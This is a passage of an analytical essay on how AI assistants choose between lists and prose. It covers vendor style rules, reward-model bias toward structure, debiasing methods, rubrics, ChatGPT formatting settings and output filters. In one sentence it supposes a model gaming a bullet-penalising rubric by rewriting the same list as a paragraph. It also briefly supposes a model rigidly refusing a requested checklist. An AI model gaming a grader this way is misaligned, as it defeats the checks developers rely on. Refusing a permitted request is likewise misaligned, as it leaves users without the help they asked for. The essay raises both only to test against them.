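The type of rule affects how easily an outsider can test whether a model follows it.

| Source of the rule | What decides the format | What a tester can check easily |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | A setting | Whether switching it off removes most formatting |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A Markdown default, with formatting used "judiciously" | Whether the answer uses valid Markdown |
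| Anthropic, 2025 | The type of request | Whether a report contains bullets |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Mainly the content and the kind of conversation | Whether a refusal contains bullets |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | The user's preferences and the context | Very little, without knowing the user |

Suppose a company's help desk uses a model to draft emails. If the model follows a fixed rule, the company can test a few dozen replies and be fairly confident about the next one. The company can learn much less from testing with an empty account if the model adapts to each customer, since some customers will have a year of saved conversations. Two customers who ask the same question may also get differently formatted answers, and neither will know whether the difference is due to their preferences or chance.

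A general instruction to consider context also makes it harder to show that the model has made a mistake. A user who gets the bulleted concert answer can only argue that the model judged the context badly, whereas a user who found bullets in one of Claude's reports in 2025 could point to the sentence that forbade them.

It would be hard to use a preamble about OpenAI's mission to choose between a list and a paragraph, although OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the preamble should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the document.

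OpenAI may have given up less predictability than this suggests. The 2025 default specified which symbols a model would use, but the word "judiciously" in it already let the model choose between a list and a paragraph.

Part of OpenAI's original case for defaults has weakened. In 2024 it said that working out the best style for each request was impractical, and in October 2025 it repeated this and added that doing so would make behaviour less predictable. Newer models can reason before they answer, so they may well choose a suitable format more easily. But people still benefit from knowing what to expect, however capable the model is.

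A model also needs a default format for when a new user asks a short question with no useful context, and its training largely determines what that default is. If the published document stops stating the default, the model still has one, but outsiders have to infer it from the answers.

### When behaviour and published rules change separately

A published rule shows how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged the same about the 2026 revision and planned to explore new training methods.

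OpenAI's release notes show that formatting can change without a new rule. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt. In February it reported that the same model more reliably put the most important information first. On May 28 it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

The notes list no change to the Model Spec between December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026, so the written guidance on formatting was probably the same throughout. The May announcement implies that GPT-5.5 Instant had been using too many bullets while OpenAI's published policy was to format judiciously. These are OpenAI's own descriptions and include no counts, so they don't show how large the changes were.

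On October 29, the day it retired the style guidance, OpenAI also released an update to make GPT-6 more concise and less flattering in ChatGPT. According to Releasebot, the update applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those who weren't signed in, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. People using GPT-6 under the same Model Spec could therefore get answers in different styles depending on their plan. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after that date to measure the new Model Spec's effect would have to separate it from the effect of this update.

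## Which remedies reduce unwanted formatting, and what do they cost?

A remedy that removes needless bullets may also remove useful ones, so a fair test has to count both the needless bullets that remain and the useful ones that are lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tries three versions of a model on 100 requests that suit prose and 100 that suit lists.

| Version | Needless formatting | Missing lists | Total errors | Answers with formatting |
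|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 5 | 65 | 155 |
| Told never to use lists | 5 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Chooses by context | 15 | 12 | 27 | 103 |

The ban makes twice as many mistakes as the version that chooses by context, because it denies a list to half of the people who needed one. A developer who counts only the answers with formatting would miss this and rate the ban best. The count would also be the same, 100, for a perfect model and for one that formatted the wrong 100 answers.

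The best policy also depends on what people ask. At these error rates, the ban would lead to the fewest mistakes if more than about 79% of an application's requests suited prose, which could easily be true of a companion app. But if a missing list did twice as much harm as a needless one, the ban would be worse than leaving the model alone, with a weighted error total of 105 against 70.

People should sort the requests by whether they need formatting, and do so before seeing any answers, because a tidy answer might make them think the formatting was needed. They should leave out requests that either format would suit, and test explicit requests for a format separately.

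### Training pairs in which the list loses

Reward models are an obvious place to start because their scores shape what the assistant learns. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured how far reward models depart from human judgement and then tried to correct them.

The researchers studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To isolate each one, they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add more of the feature, and rewrite it again to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, because any rewriting can introduce small changes that affect a score. In one example, the plain answer names three benefits of exercise in a sentence, and the structured answer numbers them.

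The researchers measured skew and miscalibration. Skew is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of three people. Both measures are needed because two judges with the same skew can still disagree. For example, if people and a reward model each chose the list in 90 of 100 pairs, they could still disagree on 20 pairs if the 10 lists each rejected were different.

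Across four open reward models, miscalibration averaged 39.4%. It was over 50% for jargon and vagueness but 12.6% for structure, the lowest of the five features. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

So on these questions, the reward models' preference for lists mostly matched a human preference. That doesn't show that the lists helped anyone. The instructions asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made the layout more noticeable than in ordinary use. The questions were also single sentences from Chatbot Arena, many of which may suit a list. In a sample of the reward models' training data, where the two answers differed in many other ways, people chose the one with a list only 65.5% of the time.

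The structure test may also be flawed. The paper's appendix prints an instruction asking GPT-4o to remove flattery where the instruction to remove structure should be. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers used that instruction, some of the "plain" answers may have kept their lists.

To correct the reward models, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples that differ from real ones in a chosen way. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as a list, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The winner stayed the same, so the new pair taught the reward model that an answer with a list can lose. For structure, they used 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

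Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
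| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The improvement came entirely from vagueness, jargon and length. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though the interval for the change includes zero, so the rise could be due to chance. The reward models' rate of preference for lists started level with people's and fell below it. The researchers call this overcorrection, and they left structure out when they later trained a model on several features at once.

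The likely problem is that the list was the rejected answer in every new pair, whatever the question. The researchers' labelling prompt did ask whether each query called for a list, but the method as described doesn't use that label to choose pairs. A better version could include pairs in both directions, with the list rejected when someone asks why their basil is wilting and preferred when someone wants to compare four phones. That would at least train the reward model to penalize both unneeded lists and missing ones.

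### Making a reward model ignore format

Other researchers have tried to separate style from content so that formatting doesn't affect the score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested this with a planted bias, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. The researchers falsely marked a bold answer as better than an identical plain one in 0.7% of the training pairs, and a list as better than its plain version in 1.4%.

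A standard reward model trained on this data scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. The new training method brought both figures close to 50%, as did an existing method. Filtering out biased examples removed only part of the bias and substantially lowered the RewardBench score, presumably because the discarded pairs also contained useful information about quality.

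Two methods from 2026 correct a reward model while it is scoring answers, so developers don't have to retrain it. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with Markdown and plain versions of the same content and defines the effect of format as the difference between their scores:

Δ = score of Markdown version − score of plain version

It then uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, to find those that respond to Markdown. Suppressing these features while the reward model scores an answer should bring Δ closer to zero. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five style biases, including length and bold text. It measures bold text by counting double asterisks, which is easy and consistent, but the count is the same whether the bold text is a decorative label or a warning about a drug interaction.

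A reward model that ignores formatting is better than a biased one, but it can't teach the assistant when to use a list. Suppose the original model in the invented example learned its habit from the replies it was fine-tuned on. If formatting no longer affects the score, training stops encouraging the 60 needless lists but doesn't discourage them. It also stops rewarding layout when someone wants to compare phones. LMSYS's style control has a similar limit, since it removes the average effect of style from a ranking but doesn't measure whether the style suited each question.

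*RM-Bench*, the test that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles, can reveal some kinds of overcorrection. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on formatting does well on the easy pairs, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one, and badly on the hard pairs. A reward model that penalizes formatting would probably show the opposite pattern. Developers who report only an improvement on hard pairs could therefore miss a new bias against Markdown. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a reward model can identify which requests need a list, because the benchmark tests only whether the model picks the correct answer.

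### Rubrics that depend on the request

A rubric written for a single request can specify whether the answer should be prose or a list. For the basil question, a criterion could be "explains in connected sentences how daily watering causes the wilting". For the house inspection with 19 defects, it could be "gives each defect separately so a builder can price it". An assistant would then earn points for prose on the first request and for a list on the second.

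A rubric can also subtract points for needless markup. Removing the points for headings or bullets from the earlier basil rubric put the complete prose answer ahead of the incomplete list. But if the list were also complete, both answers would score 8, and GRPO would not favor either one. A 2-point penalty for needless bullets would lower the complete list's score to 6, so training would favor the prose.

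A rubric that penalises needless bullets depends on someone deciding which bullets are needless. If developers penalise all bullets in every rubric, answers that need a list, such as an inspection report, will lose it. If they ask an AI grader to decide whether the bullets were needed, they rely on the kind of judge that Zhang and colleagues found to favour formatting. It may be safer to decide whether an answer needs bullets when writing the rubric, before anyone has seen an answer, and to have a person check a sample of those decisions.

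The results so far are indirect. The 2025 checklist study tested how well models followed explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how they format answers when the prompt doesn't mention format. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied gave little weight to avoiding faults, so penalties for needless markup could still be added. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found mixed results for structure, which is a reason to also test whether models omit useful lists.

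### Instructions, examples and the stated display

Most people who dislike an assistant's formatting can't retrain the assistant, but they can tell it how to format its answers. In Freeburg's essay test, a short instruction to write prose removed nearly all the markup. It is harder to write an instruction that works for future questions.

Besides stating where the reply will appear, a developer can set a default and make an exception to it:

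> Replies appear as plain text on a phone. Answer in a few sentences. If the reader has to carry out steps in order, put each step on its own line with a number.

An exception for explicit requests matters because a flat ban on formatting can conflict with what a user asks for. For example, someone who asks a help desk assistant for a numbered list might get a paragraph because the developer wrote the ban with casual conversation in mind.

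Under Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude may use lists when asked to and should always comply when someone asks for no bullets, headers or bold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page, reproduces the prompt in English.

A developer also has to tell the model how each channel displays text, since one account can use several channels. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some Pro users in the United States began to get text messages on October 28, 2026 from their "dot", an always-on agent that they can also use in the ChatGPT app. The dot has the same memory in both places, but a table that looks fine in the app may be unreadable in a text message, so remembering that a user likes tables isn't enough to choose the right format.

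Examples can show a model things that are hard to put into a rule. A developer might include both the prose answer to the concert question and a table comparing four phones, so that the examples cover both formats. If every example is prose, the model may use prose for every answer. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it can recommend positive and negative examples to people who want help with prompting.

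In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude never to use bullet points when declining a task. But in one of the prompt's sample replies, Claude declines to draw the cover of a children's book and offers two alternatives as a numbered list. This may not break the rule, but a numbered list looks much the same on the page. A model could learn from the example to use lists in refusals despite the rule, so developers should check the layout of their examples even when the examples are about something else.

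Instructions and examples are quick to change. If a new rule removes lists that readers need, the developer can rewrite it the next day. But each rule applies only where somebody has included it, and if a developer forgets, the model uses the formatting it learned in training.

### ChatGPT's control for headers and lists

ChatGPT users can choose more, less or default for headers and lists, with separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI announced the headers and lists control on December 19, 2025, after some users had complained about the tone of GPT-5.2. It was still available in October 2026, when Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, recommended setting all four controls to "Less" for work.

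OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the choices with a request for job interview tips. The "more" answer is a checklist, and the "less" answer is a short paragraph. Only the paragraph gives a reason for researching the company, which is that it lets the user "speak specifically about why the role fits". The checklist includes planning an outfit and route, while the paragraph only mentions confirming "your logistics". Someone preparing the night before might prefer the list, but a first-time interviewee might learn more from the paragraph.

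OpenAI says that answers will be just as long and complete when users choose less warmth or enthusiasm. It makes no such promise about choosing fewer headers and lists. That may be an oversight, but the example suggests that removing a list can also remove some detail.

The main drawback is that the setting applies to everything a person asks, while the right format depends on the question. Someone who chooses "Less" to avoid bulleted replies to small talk may also get fewer tables when comparing phones. In the invented test, the setting would probably remove needless lists but also some useful ones, unless the model also uses judgement. OpenAI leaves some room for that. It describes "more" as adding extra formatting "when it helps", and "less" as relying more on paragraphs, which is weaker than a ban on formatting.

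Komando warns that custom instructions or saved memories can override or weaken the personality a user has picked. A user who once asked for "organised notes" might still get headers after choosing "Less", without knowing why. Komando also says the personality settings affect how ChatGPT talks to the user, while emails and résumés follow the user's instructions for that piece of writing. This is sensible, since someone who wants prose in conversation may still need bullets on a résumé.

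OpenAI has also begun to leave more of the choice to the model. On October 7, 2026, it introduced an "Intelligent UI" for ChatGPT, which can add diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and tools such as calculators, or use simple text when that works best. This could work better than a list for the job offers or the phones, but it also creates new ways to over-format. The concert question might now get an interactive travel planner, which the user would have to operate to get an answer ("probably") that fits in one sentence. The release notes include no figures on how often the system chooses well.

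### Does an instruction last through a long conversation?

A request for prose in the first message may have less effect by the fortieth. The model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so a single bulleted reply gives later ones an example to follow. This is plausible because base models readily continue in the format they are shown, but it is an inference from a different setting.

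Anthropic evidently sees a risk that Claude will follow instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. Its prompt describes a "long_conversation_reminder", a note Anthropic can attach to a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. The reminder should have more influence near the latest message than the same words would dozens of messages earlier. The prompt doesn't show how quickly instructions lose influence without the reminder or how well the reminder works for formatting.

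Freeburg tested long answers, which are a different problem from long conversations, on only three topics. When told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 cut them by two thirds in 1,000-word essays (from 11.51 to 3.86 per 1,000 words), but by only half in 5,000-word essays (from 14.03 to 6.97). The instruction may have weakened as the text grew, or it may have been harder to follow in longer essays from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 used no em dashes at either length when told not to. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results don't help here.

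An assistant can also follow a formatting instruction for too long. Suppose someone writes about their father's death and asks the assistant not to reply in bullet points. Twenty messages later, they ask what to bring to the registrar's office. They may still want prose, or they may have objected only to receiving condolences in bullet points. Anthropic's rule that Claude should always honour such a request would favour prose. If the user explicitly asks for a checklist, the assistant should provide one.

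A useful test would give a model one formatting instruction and then ask it forty mixed questions. Researchers could count needless and missing lists at each point in the conversation. If needless lists became more common, the instruction would be losing its effect. The test could also include a few explicit requests that contradict the instruction, such as a request for a checklist, to see whether the model applies the instruction too rigidly and refuses.

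Settings help because users don't have to repeat them. Choosing fewer headers and lists affects both the current chat and new ones. But changes to custom instructions, where users describe in their own words how ChatGPT should respond, affect only future conversations, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. Someone who adds "no bullets" there halfway through a chat and sees no difference may wrongly conclude that the instruction doesn't work.

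### What is left when the symbols go

The most dependable way to remove markup is a filter, a small program that deletes or converts the symbols after the model has written its answer, so it works as well on the fortieth reply as on the first. In a text-message service, it can keep stray asterisks out of messages even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

But a filter has no information about why the symbols are there. If it deletes every pair of single asterisks, which Markdown uses for italics, it turns "5\*3\*2" into "532". If it deletes the vertical bars from a table of phone prices, the reader can no longer tell which price belongs to which phone. Converting the formatting is safer than deleting it. The filter could leave code alone, keep the numbers on steps, and turn each table row into a sentence or a labelled line.

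Even a perfect filter changes only the display. When it removes the bullets from the basil answer, the user gets four disconnected sentences that still don't explain why the plant is wilting. A second model could rewrite them as connected prose, but this would delay the reply and might add a causal claim that the original answer didn't make.

A developer who counts only Markdown symbols would score the filtered basil answer as a complete success. In the invented test, deleting the markup from every answer would leave no formatted answers, but the 60 that needed connected prose would still read like lists, and many of the 95 with useful lists would be harder to follow.

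Instructions to avoid formatting can also leave traces of it in the prose. A model told not to use bullets can write "First... Second... Third..." instead, or start each sentence with a label and a colon. Freeburg lists formulaic transitions and colons before lists as signs that the habit has survived in prose, but counted only em dashes. These often persisted when models dropped their markup. Only two of the twelve models used more em dashes when told to write prose, and Freeburg attributes both small increases to chance. The evidence therefore shows that some habits outlast a formatting ban, but not that the ban causes new ones.

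If a rubric deducts points for bullets, a model could keep its score by writing the same list as a paragraph. This is still worth checking for, especially after training, but a grader would have to judge whether the sentences depend on each other, which takes longer than searching for hyphens.

### Changing the model, the conversation or the display

The remedies differ most in what they change, and so in how far a mistake spreads.

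| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | The learned tendency | Can teach the model to avoid useful lists |
| Reward models that ignore format | The learned tendency | No reward for a format that suits the question |
| Rubrics written per request | The learned tendency | Somebody has to judge what each request needs |
| System prompts, developer instructions and examples | Conversations in one application | Can conflict with what a user asks for |
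| User settings | One person's conversations | Same preference for very different questions |
| A request in the chat | Usually one conversation | May fade, or last after the user's needs change |
| Filters | Only the display | Can destroy useful structure and can't repair the reasoning |

Training can help people even when neither they nor the application's developer has done anything about formatting. It is also the hardest remedy to undo. If training makes a model avoid lists too much, every application built on it starts with the same problem, and thousands of developers have to instruct it to use lists. Some developers already had to ask for Markdown when they used GPT-5.

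Changes to the conversation are better for anything that depends on the application, because training can't establish in advance that a particular reply will be sent as a text message. A developer who knows this should say so in the conversation, describe what the reader is probably trying to do, and allow for explicit formatting requests. The filter then only has to remove the occasional stray symbol, which is much easier than turning a heavily formatted reply into conversational prose.

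The easiest remedy for a user is to ask again, for example "Can you explain that in a paragraph?" This takes a few seconds and doesn't affect anyone else's answers. It works less well for people who don't realise that the bullets left something out. The person with the basil, for example, may water it without asking a follow-up question.
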